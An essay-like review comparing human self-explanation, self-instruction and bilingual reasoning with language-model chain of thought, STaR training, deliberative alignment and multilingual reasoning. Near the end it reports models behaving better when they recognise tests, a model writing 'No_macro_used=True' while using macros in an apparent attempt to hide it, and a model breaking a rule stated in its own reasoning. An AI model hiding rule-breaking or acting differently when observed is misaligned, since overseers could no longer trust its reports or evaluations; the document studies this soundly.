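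Explaining may also expose conflicts between what a learner believes and what a text says. One boy believed that blood flows from the lungs straight to the rest of the body. When he read that it returns to the heart, he explained that it has to go back there first, and so corrected his belief. About a quarter of the students' explanations were wrong, but these did little damage, perhaps because the sentences that followed could contradict them. Explaining can also reveal gaps in people's knowledge without any new text. People tend to think they understand how a zipper works until they try to explain it.

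A third possibility is that explaining makes people look for general patterns. Lombrozo cites experiments in which people prompted to explain examples were more likely to discover a broad pattern in them.

Looking for patterns while explaining can do harm. In *The hazards of explanation* (2013), Joseph Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder found that people who explained examples learned categories less well when the pattern had exceptions. Suppose eight of ten birds fit the rule that large ones eat fish. Someone who tries to explain every case may settle on the rule and get the other two wrong, while someone who memorises the birds gets all ten right. This finding is good evidence that explaining leads people to look for patterns, because if it helped only by making them spend more time and effort, it should have helped here too. Chain of thought also lowers models' accuracy on categories with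 exceptions, perhaps for a similar reason.

### STaR: training a model on its own explanations

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", had a language model learn from explanations that it wrote itself. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For one task, they started with 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the correct answers, and only ten example explanations, which they call rationales. The method then works as follows:

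1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for each question.
2. The program keeps the rationales that led to the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program reveals the right answer, and the model tries to write a rationale that leads to it. If it succeeds, the program keeps the rationale and removes the hint.
4. The program fine-tunes the original model on everything it has kept, which means continuing its training on this smaller set of text.
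5. The new model starts again at step 1, and the process repeats until accuracy stops improving.

One question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. If the model chooses "fruit market", step 3 gives it the correct answer, "grocery cart". The model might then write that the answer should be a place where people put groceries before paying.

Without step 3, the model learns nothing from questions it can't already answer. In a separate test on addition, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with step 3. Without it, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it could do longer ones.

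Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 "rationalization", a word that usually means inventing a respectable reason after the fact. Lombrozo describes how people might also learn by rationalizing. A child might copy their parents by checking inside a shoe before putting it on and, when asked why, guess that there could be spiders. If that is why the family does it, the child has learned something true by justifying a habit. The right answer in STaR plays the same part as the habit, because both narrow down which reasons could be correct.

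A correct answer doesn't guarantee a sound rationale, though. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the right answer on 40 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 60. With five options, 12 guesses will be right on average, so 12 of the 52 rationales it keeps (23%) will be unsound. With two options, 30 of 70 (43%) will be unsound. A student's textbook may contradict a bad explanation, but this program checks only the answer.

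A later method, V-STaR, also uses the wrong solutions, training a second model on them to judge whether a solution is right. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that V-STaR improved accuracy by 4 to 17% on common mathematics and programming tests.

### More computation or changed weights

A language model can gain from explaining in two ways. Writing an explanation gives it more computation before it answers, and training on the explanation changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Lombrozo gives an example that involves only the extra computation. Asked whether 420 is 60% of 700, GPT-4 first answered no, then did the multiplication and corrected itself. Its weights stayed the same, so it could make the same mistake in a new conversation.

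STaR involves both. These are GPT-J's scores on the questions about everyday life:

| | Answers immediately | Writes a rationale first |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20.9% | 36.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 60.0% | 72.5% |

The 60.0% comes from fine-tuning on answers alone and the 72.5% from STaR. Writing rationales and fine-tuning each helped without the other. STaR's 12.5-point advantage over ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't measure how much the model learned from its rationales, because the STaR-trained model also had more computation when it answered. One could test this by making that model answer immediately. A score above 60.0% would mean that training on rationales had improved what the network can do without writing, much as practice lets an adult add 7 and 8 without counting.

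On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-J scored almost the same before fine-tuning whether it wrote out its reasoning (3.1%) or not (3.0%). After fine-tuning, it scored 10.7% with STaR, compared with 5.8% when trained on answers alone. GPT-J apparently had to learn how to use its own written reasoning on these problems.

The students in the blood study took their test at least a week after reading, so the gain didn't come only from thinking longer at that moment. They could consult the passage during the test, but the four who had explained most looked up only 2 of the 54 answers on average, compared with 11 for four who had explained little.

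Lombrozo also describes artificial agents that learned to predict explanations of their tasks. They did better on problems about relations and causes than agents that received the explanations as input. This result resembles LearnLab's finding about producing explanations. The agents' benefit probably came from changes to their weights, since they predicted the explanations during training.

### Rewarding thoughts that help predict text

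STaR needs questions with known answers, but most text doesn't come in that form. Zelikman and colleagues later developed Quiet-STaR, which *Reasoning Beyond Limits* describes as generating a thought alongside each token prediction. Training favours thoughts that make the following text easier to predict. For example, a passage might state that the septum divides the heart and then that a hole in it is dangerous. A thought about blood mixing would make the second statement easier to predict. This resembles how the students filled gaps in their textbook.

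Two methods from 2025 apply the idea to pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong and colleagues reward the model if, after thinking, it correctly guesses the next token. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh and colleagues reward a thought according to how much it improves the prediction:

reward = log P(next token | text, thought) − log P(next token | text).

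A slowly updated copy of the model supplies the second term. If a thought raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39; if it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69. A sensible thought that doesn't change the prediction gets a reward of zero. Neither method checks whether the thought is true, so a false thought is also rewarded if it makes the correct token more likely.

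### Training on traces that explain nothing

If models learn from the content of an explanation, irrelevant explanations should be much less useful. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this by training transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a solution and a trace of the steps that a standard search algorithm took to find it. Training on these traces worked better than training on solutions alone, but the models often reached correct solutions after writing invalid traces. The researchers then paired each maze with an unrelated trace. Models trained on these examples did about as well as those trained on the correct traces, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

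This seems to conflict with STaR. When Zelikman and colleagues had the model choose words more randomly, it reached more right answers through bad reasoning, and training on that reasoning hurt performance. In arithmetic, the written steps became nonsensical and the model stopped improving. The results may differ because STaR repeatedly trains a model on text from its predecessor, so errors can build up, whereas Stechly and colleagues took their traces from a working algorithm and always kept the correct solution. Written addition, with its carries, may also depend more on its steps than their task does.

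A model trained on unrelated traces learns to write text that carries no information about the maze it is solving, so it can't use that text to work out its answer. The text may still help as filler does, though filler isn't always enough, since placeholder text did little to prime Llama for Countdown. Or the benefit may come entirely from training, in which case the model should do just as well when it skips the trace and answers immediately.

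Gap-filling is the proposed explanation for the human effect that has the clearest counterpart in models. STaR's rationales and the thoughts in Quiet-STaR both supply steps that the original text leaves out. Noticing conflicts has a weaker counterpart, because in STaR the program, not the model, detects the wrong answer. Pattern-seeking is harder to judge, because generalising well does not prove that a model has learned from an explanation. The STaR model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums after training on shorter ones, but the maze models also coped with unfamiliar problems after training on irrelevant traces.

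None of these mechanisms can explain the maze result, and people probably would not show the same effect. Even the students' wrong explanations were about the sentence they had just read, and LearnLab's students learned little from paraphrasing, though they were also producing words. A closer test would have students read about the heart and, after each sentence, recite an explanation from a chapter on volcanoes. If they learned as much as students who explained the text about the heart, psychologists would need a new account of self-explanation.

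## Verbal instructions as a means of self-control

People also talk to themselves to control what they do. Someone at a buffet may silently say "leave it alone" and walk past the cake. If the words help, they act as a cue, but the person could also say them and still take the cake. Psychologists have studied this gap between stating a rule and following it, both in children and in patients with brain injuries, and it now matters for language models too.

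### Pressing and holding back

Alexander Luria, a student of Vygotsky, studied how words come to control children's actions. *The Directive Function of Speech in Development and Dissolution* (1959) describes children of 12 to 14 months who knew the word "fish" and would hand over a toy fish on request. When a brightly coloured toy cat lay halfway to the fish, they looked at the fish and reached towards it, but picked up the cat instead.

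Slightly older children also followed what they were told less well than what they saw. Children aged 20 to 24 months who watched an adult hide a coin in a new place could still find it after ten seconds. When the adult only told them about the new place and made them wait, they went back to the old one.

In the best-known experiments, children held a rubber bulb and had to press it when a red light came on but not when a blue one did. Children aged 3 to 3½ could repeat this rule correctly, but after a few attempts they pressed for both colours. Some then assured the experimenter that the instruction had been to press every time. They did much better when an adult said "Press!" or "Don't press!" at each light. Luria's colleagues therefore asked children to give themselves these commands.

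| Age | Effect of the child's own commands |
|---|---|
| 2 to 2½ | Saying "Press!" took so much effort that the pressing stopped |
| 3 to 3½ | "Press!" helped, but children who said "Don't press!" pressed harder |
| 4 to 4½ | "Don't press!" held the hand back, and children soon no longer needed to say it |

Luria explains the middle row by arguing that speaking is itself a movement. In three-year-olds, the burst of activity from saying "Don't press!" spreads to the hand, and the meaning of the words controls the hand only when children are older.

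The best evidence that meaning matters came from children aged 9 to 12 whose self-control had suffered after an illness or brain injury. When the lights came quickly, these children remembered the rule but pressed at the wrong colour, often adding "Oops!" or "Wrong again!" Saying "Press!" and "Don't press!" almost eliminated the mistakes, but saying "I see!" at every light did not help, so talking in time with the lights was not enough. However, the two commands also required the children to tell the colours apart before acting, which "I see!" did not. Saying "red" and "blue" might have worked just as well, and testing this would have shown whether the children needed a command or only a name for the colour.

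Patients with large frontal lobe injuries knew the instruction but alternated between pressing and holding back in a fixed pattern, regardless of the light. Speaking the commands did not help and sometimes made their performance worse.

### Mixed replications

Luria's paper gives no error rates or numbers of children, so confidence in the results depends largely on whether other researchers could repeat them. In *The Function of Instructed Speech in Young Children's Performance of a Task*, Hostetter (1973) reviews attempts to repeat them by Jarvis, by Joynt and Cambourne, and by Miller and colleagues, then reports a new one.

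| Study | Time between lights | Effect of the child's own commands |
|---|---|---|
| Luria's laboratory | 2 to 4.5 s | Depended on age, as above |
| Jarvis (1964) | 0.25 to 1 s | Did not depend on age |
| Joynt and Cambourne (1968) | About 1 s | Luria's order of stages, but in older children |
| Miller and colleagues (1970) | 1 to 2 s | Children of every age did best in silence |
| Hostetter (1973) | 4 s | Some benefit after practice, for unclear reasons |

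The short intervals are a serious problem because a three-year-old can hardly recognise a light, say "Don't press!" and control their hand in under a second. The speech may have been just another task. Some of these studies also started with children who were nearly four, too old for the stage in which "Don't press!" is supposed to backfire.

Hostetter avoided both problems by testing 36 children aged between two years five months and three and a half years, with four seconds between flashes. There was only one light, and the children had to say "push", squeeze a ball, or do both. Between two rounds of tests, some practised speaking, some practised a hand movement and some just played. Both kinds of practice led to improvement, but speaking practice had no special benefit.

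In the second round, the children squeezed correctly more often than before, but only when they also had to speak. Although this looks like support for Luria, the word can't have triggered each squeeze, because many of the correct squeezes came with a missing word or extra ones. Hostetter suggests that talking aloud keeps children attentive during a dull task that gives them little feedback. On a final test with the same light, the children had to put a block in a box instead of squeezing a ball, and they did far better. They had also had more practice by then, but the result makes it doubtful that three-year-olds have a general inability to act on a rule.

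McCracken (1968), in *Regulation of behaviour by speech in pre-school children*, tested 54 Canadian children and found that self-control improved with age but saying "press" and "don't press" did not help. David Bloor's thesis also reports results that conflict with Luria's theory. Bloor proposes that speech and movement are separate activities that compete for limited capacity. This would explain why Luria's two-year-olds stopped pressing when they spoke, and why the speech of the children in Hostetter's study suffered when they also had to squeeze.

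The psychologist Robert Wozniak defended the Soviet work in a 1972 review, blaming the failed replications on unsuitable methods and arguing that the broader theory doesn't depend on these particular effects. If so, the effects can't be used as evidence for the theory either. In *The Making of Mind*, Luria later acknowledged the conflicting results. He called the tasks laboratory models and thought that even small differences in the commands could matter at this age. For example, "Don't press" contains the word "press".

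The finding that children can know a rule without keeping to it has held up better than Luria's account of how speech helps them keep to it. Diamond and Taylor (1996), in *Development of an aspect of executive control*, gave 160 children aged 3½ to 7 another of Luria's tasks, in which the child taps once when the experimenter taps twice, and twice when the experimenter taps once. All the children showed that they understood the rules. Most started well, but over 16 trials the younger ones got worse, most often by continuing to follow only one of the two rules. McCracken found that the reverse can also happen, since being able to repeat the instructions did not necessarily come before being able to follow them.

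### Teaching children to instruct themselves

If children gain self-control by taking over an adult's instructions, teaching impulsive children to do this might help them. In 1971, the psychologists Meichenbaum and Goodman trained impulsive children to instruct themselves aloud, then in a whisper, and finally in silence. According to Hostetter, Meichenbaum had already found that impulsive children pressed at the wrong signal less often when they said "don't push" aloud than when they worked in silence.

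Harris (1982), in *Cognitive-Behavior Modification*, describes two problems children can have with self-directed speech. A child with a production deficiency doesn't come up with helpful words, while a child with a mediational deficiency produces them but they have no effect on behaviour. Self-instruction training supplies words, so it should help with the first problem, but it offers much less to a child who already says "Don't press!" while pressing. Harris found that children with learning disabilities said very little to themselves that was relevant to a problem-solving task. After training, most of their self-talk was relevant, and they did better and persisted for longer.

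The improvement is hard to carry over to other settings. In the 1970s, Camp, Blom and colleagues wrote that several programmes, including Meichenbaum and Goodman's, had reduced impulsivity "in the testing situation". A child who has learned to say "go slowly" while doing a puzzle may not think to say it in the playground, or may say it but be too excited for it to work.

Reviewers have judged the later research differently. Dush, Hirt and Schroeder (1989), in *Self-statement modification in the treatment of child behavior disorders*, combined 48 controlled studies of treatments that changed what children said to themselves. On average, treated children did about half a standard deviation better than children who had a placebo or no treatment. If scores follow a normal curve, about 69% of treated children would do better than the average child in the comparison groups. Six years later, Diaz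 and Berk were much more pessimistic, concluding that such training had repeatedly failed.

These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Dush and colleagues averaged over many kinds of outcome, and the benefit varied considerably with the outcome, the children's age, the therapist's experience and the length of follow-up. An average benefit of half a standard deviation can therefore include large gains on a test straight after training and very small gains in class months later. Diaz and Berk asked whether the training achieved what parents and teachers wanted.

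Diaz and Berk also question four assumptions behind the training. The first is that these children lack private speech or use it poorly, which Harris's results give some support. The second is that hearing an adult's self-talk will make them produce more of their own. The third is that speech and action are naturally coordinated, but Luria's children could say one thing and do another. The fourth, that speech becomes inner speech by getting quieter, is Watson's theory rather than Vygotsky's, and rehearsing an adult's sentence more and more quietly leaves out most of the process Vygotsky described.

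### Restraint without inner speech

Adults don't need to say "Don't press!" aloud, but they might still say it silently. Tullett and Inzlicht (2010) tested this in *The voice of self-control* with a go/no-go task, in which people press a button for one symbol and hold back for others. Most of the symbols called for a press, which made pressing the impulsive response (Open Magazine, *Heed Your Inner Voice*). Participants repeated the word "computer" to occupy their inner speech (British Psychological Society). They pressed more readily while repeating the word than while doing a spatial task on the side, and the difference was larger in a version of the go/no-go task that involved switching.

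This fits the finding that suppression makes it harder to switch between adding and subtracting. In both cases, people may use words to remember which rule applies now, and fall back on the usual response without them. Alternatively, if speaking tends to set off movement, as Luria believed it did in three-year-olds, repeating "computer" might have made people readier to press. Foot tapping at the same pace would be a useful further control because it also involves repeated movement.

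The researchers compare their result to telling oneself to "keep going" on a treadmill or counting to ten in an argument, but these comparisons are much looser. Holding back a button press takes a fraction of a second, while staying on a treadmill takes minutes and gives people time to find other ways to motivate themselves. Counting to ten contains no instruction and may work simply by using up time.

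People can also give themselves verbal instructions in advance. Someone going to a party might decide, "If anyone offers me cake, I'll ask for coffee." Psychologists call this an if-then plan or implementation intention. According to Peter Gollwitzer, whose work on the subject is the best known, making the plan ties the situation to the response, so that the offer of cake later triggers the request for coffee more or less automatically. The plan is a small case of amortized computation, because the person does the verbal work once, when making the plan.

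An if-then plan has the same form as Luria's instruction "When the light flashes, you will press the ball". Children just under two could not use it as a plan. They looked for the light when they heard the first half and pressed the ball when they heard the second. So using such a plan requires the ability to wait for the situation to arise before acting on the words.

Suppression could help show whether self-control depends on a stored plan or on continuing self-talk. People could repeat "Monday" either while they form the plan or later, when the cake arrives. Suppression should interfere mainly during planning if the plan has made the response automatic, but more when the cake arrives if people rely on silently reminding themselves.

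### Models trained to reason about written rules

Some developers train language models to recall a rule before acting. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2024 under the name deliberative alignment. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) sets it out, a teacher model receives a user's prompt p together with the relevant safety policies π, and writes a chain of thought c and a response r. A student model then learns from these examples to produce the reasoning and the response from the prompt alone:

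teacher: (p, π) → (c, r)
student: p → (c, r)

The student's input doesn't include the policy, so the student has to supply the relevant rule from what it learned in training. Guan and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, then applied reinforcement learning. Other researchers use a strong teacher to train a weaker student.

*STAR-1* (2025) is an open version of the idea with about a thousand training examples. Its policies cover eight categories of harm and draw on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy includes an objective and instructions for responding. For instance, a request for help writing a deceptive email to steal someone's banking details falls under privacy and personal data, so the teacher reasons about that policy before it answers.

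The method resembles Vygotsky's account of development, in which an adult first states the rule and the child later supplies it. It also raises the same problem as Luria's experiments, because a model that can state a rule may not follow it. Even the teacher models in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, which had the policies in their input, gave harmful responses to some of the training prompts, though larger teachers did so less often.

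Safer answers after training also would not prove that reciting the rule made them safer. The examples teach the student both to write about the policy and to give a safe response. The student might learn to refuse requests about stolen banking details directly, and write out the policy only because its examples did. To test this, researchers could train one copy on the full examples, a second on the responses alone, and a third on responses preceded by equally long reasoning that mentions no rule. The third copy serves the same purpose as "I see!" in Luria's experiments. If it behaves as safely as the first, the rule adds nothing beyond the effect of the extra text.

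Researchers could test whether the written rule matters when the model answers by editing the trace. If the model has written that it must refuse to help steal personal data, they can change "must refuse" to "may help" and let it continue. If the model then helps, it was following the written rule, but if it still refuses, it has probably learned the rule in its weights.

In arithmetic, users usually want an answer that follows the written steps. It is less clear that a model should depend so closely on its text when applying safety rules. A model that follows whatever rule appears in its trace is easy to mislead. One that refuses regardless of that rule is harder to manipulate, but it may also refuse when a legitimate exception applies, such as when someone needs a sample deceptive email to train bank staff to recognise one.

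Being tested can also change how a model behaves. This is a particular concern with covert actions, in which a model secretly does something that its developers or users would not want, and which Apollo Research and OpenAI studied in a 2025 follow-up on deliberative alignment. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and in 1% when it does. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is

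0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%.

Now suppose training does nothing except raise recognition to 80%. The measured rate falls to

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

With these invented numbers, the model appears to have become about three times as trustworthy, although it would behave as before wherever it saw no sign of a test. A lower rate after training is convincing only if the rate also falls in cases where the model doesn't suspect a test, and a trace that never mentions testing is imperfect evidence that the model doesn't suspect one.

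### Rules recited and broken

Claude Mythos Preview's script used macros while setting the variable "No_macro_used=True", much as the three-year-old said "Don't press!" while pressing. The child's words were a failed attempt at control, and nobody supposes they were meant to fool the experimenter. The model's variable looks more like something written for someone checking the script, because the verbalizer's output suggested that the model was hiding its intent.

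The "Baby Shark" experiment is closer to Luria's explanation. Researchers steered a model into using a tool despite the limitation stated in its own reasoning. Luria thought that, similarly, children's excitement about pressing overpowered a rule they still remembered. He had to infer this competing influence from the children's behaviour, whereas the researchers had added theirs and could vary its strength. The model also gave a justification for using the tool, much as some of the children decided that the rule had been to press for both colours.

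The children in Luria's experiments did better when an adult repeated the command at each light. Researchers could try the same with a model working through a long task. They could state a rule once at the start of some runs, and in others have the program repeat it just before every risky step. If the model breaks the rule only when it is stated once, it probably needs a timely reminder. If it breaks the rule just as often with the reminders, repeating the rule more is unlikely to help.

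## Which language bilinguals and multilingual models reason in

Someone adding 47 and 38 in French might silently say, "sept et huit, quinze; je pose cinq et je retiens un", where an English speaker would say "carry one". If these words help people calculate, bilinguals should do worse in a language they have rarely used for sums, but the language should hardly matter if they reach the result without the words and only then put it into them.

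A drop in performance after a change of language is better evidence about whether reasoning depends on words than no drop is. In addition, the French "je retiens un" and the English "carry one" record the same digit, so someone equally practised in both languages could switch without a drop and still depend on the words. A drop can also mislead, because people may have misunderstood the question rather than reasoned badly in the weaker language. To rule this out, researchers need to keep the question in one language and change only the language of the reasoning, which is easy with models and hard with people.

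### The language of inner speech

In *Self-reported use and perception of the L1 and L2*, the linguist Jean-Marc Dewaele surveyed 386 people who said they were fully proficient in their first and second languages and used both constantly. They still preferred their first language for inner speech, mental calculation and expressing feelings. In a separate analysis, Dewaele found that how often people used a language in general best predicted whether they used it for mental calculation. The age at which they started learning it also helped predict this, but ranked last of seven predictors. People who start a language early probably also use it more, so this ranking doesn't show which factor causes the preference.

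*The auditory‐verbal hallucinations of Welsh–English bilingual people* studied 37 bilinguals who hear voices. Psychologists often explain such voices as inner speech that people don't recognise as their own. All five people who had learned English first heard voices only or mainly in English. Those who had learned Welsh first, or both languages together, heard Welsh, English or both. The pattern fits an effect of the age at which people learn a language, though five people is a very small group.

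The choice of language also depends on the topic and the purpose. According to *Second Language as an Exemptor from Sociocultural Norms*, emotional topics are the most common reason bilinguals slip from one language into another. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report that less fluent learners use inner speech in their second language to rehearse what they are about to say, while more fluent speakers also use it for abstract and less deliberate thinking.

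### Sums learned in one language

People may prefer to reason in one language without needing it. In *Language and number*, Spelke and Tsivkin (2001) tested whether bilinguals need a particular language by teaching them new problems in each of their languages. The eight people in the first experiment were native Russian speakers who had started learning English at about 15. Some problems were exact, such as adding fifty-four and forty-eight, and others were approximate, such as judging whether the cube root of twenty-nine is closer to three or four. All the numbers appeared as words.

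After two days of practice, the participants took tests in both languages. In this experiment and two later ones, people retrieved exact numbers more effectively in the language they had practised in. They did equally well in both languages on approximate numbers and on facts without numbers, such as those in a made-up history lesson. Poor English can't explain the result, because people who had practised in either language did worse on exact numbers in the other. A general benefit from being tested in the language of the lesson can't explain it either, because people had also learned the approximate problems in words.

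The participants also did better on the exact problems they had practised than on new ones, which suggests that they had memorised some of the answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can store an amortized step, such as a memorised sum, in a particular language, but weaker evidence that they work out unfamiliar sums in words. *Cognitive and Neural Differences in Exact and Approximate Arithmetic* makes a similar distinction. It found no link between exact multi-digit calculation and the brain's language network, and suggests that earlier studies found one because they used single-digit problems, whose answers people could retrieve from memory.

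Language may matter more for learning exact numbers than for using them. *The relation between language and arithmetic in bilinguals* cites studies of Amazonian peoples whose languages have few or no words for numbers above five, or in some cases above two. They can handle larger quantities approximately but not exactly. They also usually have little schooling, so the missing words may not be the only reason.

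*Number transcoding in bilinguals* describes a replication of the training experiment with teenagers in German–French schools, who also did worse after switching from the language in which they had practised. Schooling is a longer form of such training. According to *Early Literacy and Numeracy Skills in Bilingual Minority Children*, adolescents and young adults did complex calculations better in the language of their schooling, but improved in their other language as they became more proficient in it.

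Some of these differences may come from switching between languages. *Reevaluating the Language of Learning Advantage in Bilingual Arithmetic* cites an older study in which Spanish–English bilinguals were slower in their less preferred language only when they had to use both languages in one session. Switching doesn't easily explain Spelke and Tsivkin's result, because they tested each language in a separate session.

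Brain studies also disagree. *Arithmetic in two languages* found no difference between languages in the areas where it expected one, although studies of German–French bilinguals had found differences. *Neural Basis of Simple Arithmetic Processing in a Native and Second Language* suggests that this is because people who learned both languages early and speak both well typically show little difference, while those who learned the second language later or speak it less fluently show more.

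### Decisions in another language

The language of a question can also affect decisions that have no correct answer. People tend to avoid risk when a choice is described in terms of lives saved, and to accept it when the same choice is described in terms of deaths. In 2012, the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues found that this inconsistency disappeared when people read the problem in a foreign language. *Emotionality differences between a native and foreign language* reports that a second research team also found slightly more rational decisions, and links the effect to the weaker emotions that a foreign language arouses. But people read the whole problem in the foreign language, so the effect may come from how they read it rather than how they reasoned.

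In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) varied the language of the prompt separately from the language the model was told to reason in. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, advised a fictional country on the last move of a strategy game. The country was already winning and its opponent couldn't retaliate, so a nuclear strike was safe but unnecessary. The table shows how often the model chose to launch, with 30 runs in each condition.

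| Prompt | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning mattered much more than that of the prompt. The cause is probably different than in people. A foreign language seems to make people less emotional, whereas Japanese made the model write more about morality. In a version without the instruction about reasoning, moral terms appeared in 80% of Japanese runs and 43% of English ones. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims.

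The effect isn't general, since five of the nine models in the study launched in most runs whatever the language. The launch rate also depended on the wording of the prompt. Just telling Sonnet to reason in English raised it from 40% to 93%. And the instruction to use Japanese might have changed the decision directly rather than through the written reasoning. Researchers could check this by translating the Japanese traces into English and having the model continue from them. If it still didn't launch, the content of the reasoning would be the cause.

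### Why reasoning models mix languages

Reasoning models often change language without any instruction. DeepSeek's R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace, so DeepSeek gave R1 a reward for consistency, equal to

words in the target language / all words in the trace,

so a 200-word trace with 180 English words would earn 0.9. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of this reward on a smaller model. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the model kept to one language, did about equally well in mathematics and did slightly worse in coding.

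Mixing languages may help a model reason. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to mathematics problems in Chinese but only 0.6% of its answers to the same problems in English. When they blocked all English words, its accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017).

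Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking words could reduce accuracy simply by forcing the model to produce less likely ones. But on fill-in questions from China's college entrance exam, the same restriction improved accuracy. The model had probably been trained on such questions mostly in Chinese, which made its habit of switching to English a disadvantage. It seems to have learned a habit that helps on average, much as people name pictures even when the names will later hurt their performance.

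Li and colleagues attribute language mixing mainly to reinforcement learning. In a smaller model, mixing increased during training, and mixed traces were correct more often than others written for the same question. DeepSeek's advantage formula would therefore make mixing more common even though no reward is given for it. The comparison between finished models is less clear because they also differed in other training. In these tests, R1-Zero mixed languages less often than R1, contrary to DeepSeek's account, perhaps because Li and colleagues set the models to always output the most likely token.

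*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) found that models mixed languages most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and more on harder problems. The answers usually stayed in the user's language, but models can switch to another language on hard problems. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), OLMo-3-7B-Think answered 77.6% of easy Chinese mathematics problems in Chinese, but only 13.9% of medium ones.

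Wang and colleagues then used logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and restricted the reasoning to one script at a time. For questions in Hindi, reasoning in the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44 to 115% compared with unrestricted reasoning, and reasoning in Hindi's own script gave the worst results. For questions in English, French or Chinese, the usual script worked best.

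When a model mixes languages in its reasoning, the meaning of the foreign words may matter more than how naturally the mixture reads. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, analysed mixed-language reasoning traces from 17 models. Correct answers were more common when the foreign words had the right meaning, but not when the mixture just read naturally. This is only a correlation, but it would be expected if later steps use the information in the text.

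### Making a model reason in the user's language

People who can't read English can't check an English trace. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, therefore began each trace with a sentence in which they stated, in the chosen language, that the model would think in that language. The table gives results for a 32-billion-parameter version of R1, averaged over 11 languages.

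| Questions | Reasoning in the chosen language, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |

The change of language clearly hurt performance on the hard questions, so the traces there contributed to the answers rather than just recording them. The table can't show whether language matters on easy questions, because the model was already using the chosen language for 94% of the grade-school problems and the added sentence changed very little.

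Training removes much of the disadvantage of reasoning in a language other than English. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters with sustained reinforcement learning in 11 languages. They rewarded some versions for reasoning in English and others for reasoning in the language of the question. The versions rewarded for English scored only 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points higher on average, depending on the model. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese. These averages exclude models that almost never reasoned in the question's language before training, because the reward would have had little to reinforce.

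Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, describes such a case. After 15,000 steps of training with a reward for Japanese, Qwen-3-8B used any Japanese in only 3.1% of its traces. A version that had first read much more Japanese text switched to reasoning in it within a few hundred steps. It remained competitive on most tests in English but did worse on several in Japanese. It also did worse than the version it came from on questions about Japanese morality and culture, so reasoning in a language doesn't automatically give a model better access to the culture. (Its training had concentrated on mathematics, coding and logic, which may have damaged its judgement elsewhere.)

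Models don't need examples of reasoning in every language. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3.35 billion parameters on reasoning in 45 languages and on ordinary questions and answers in additional languages. It reasoned in the language of the question over 93% of the time across 60 languages. They conclude that reasoning is largely independent of language. The result shows that a model can transfer reasoning to a new language, but this one still needed plenty of English reasoning data for hard mathematics. The result also doesn't show that the model could do without writing out its reasoning.

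### Shared concepts and what they leave to language

Models' internal activity helps explain why reasoning can transfer between languages and still get worse when the language changes. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The same units for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and other units then selected a word in the right language. When the researchers replaced the units for opposites with units for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language.

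Wang and colleagues matched each of a model's internal states to the closest token. When the model read Hindi, the closest tokens in the middle layers were mostly in the Latin alphabet, and Hindi script appeared only in layers near the end. This doesn't prove that the model translates into English. English dominates the training text, so a concept shared by many languages may lie closest to its English name.

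Even if the concepts are shared, each written step has to turn a concept into words, and the next pass has to recover the concept from them. Suppose this works 99.9% of the time in English and 99.8% in Telugu, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Over 10 steps, the chances of getting everything right are 99% and 98%. Over 200 steps, they are

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82% and 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 67%.

A small weakness in a language could therefore be almost invisible on easy problems and costly on hard ones.

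Language may also be causally linked to the concepts themselves. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calls two concepts causally separable if changing one inside the model leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. If Touchent's result holds up, language and the willingness to launch a strike are not causally separable in Claude Sonnet.

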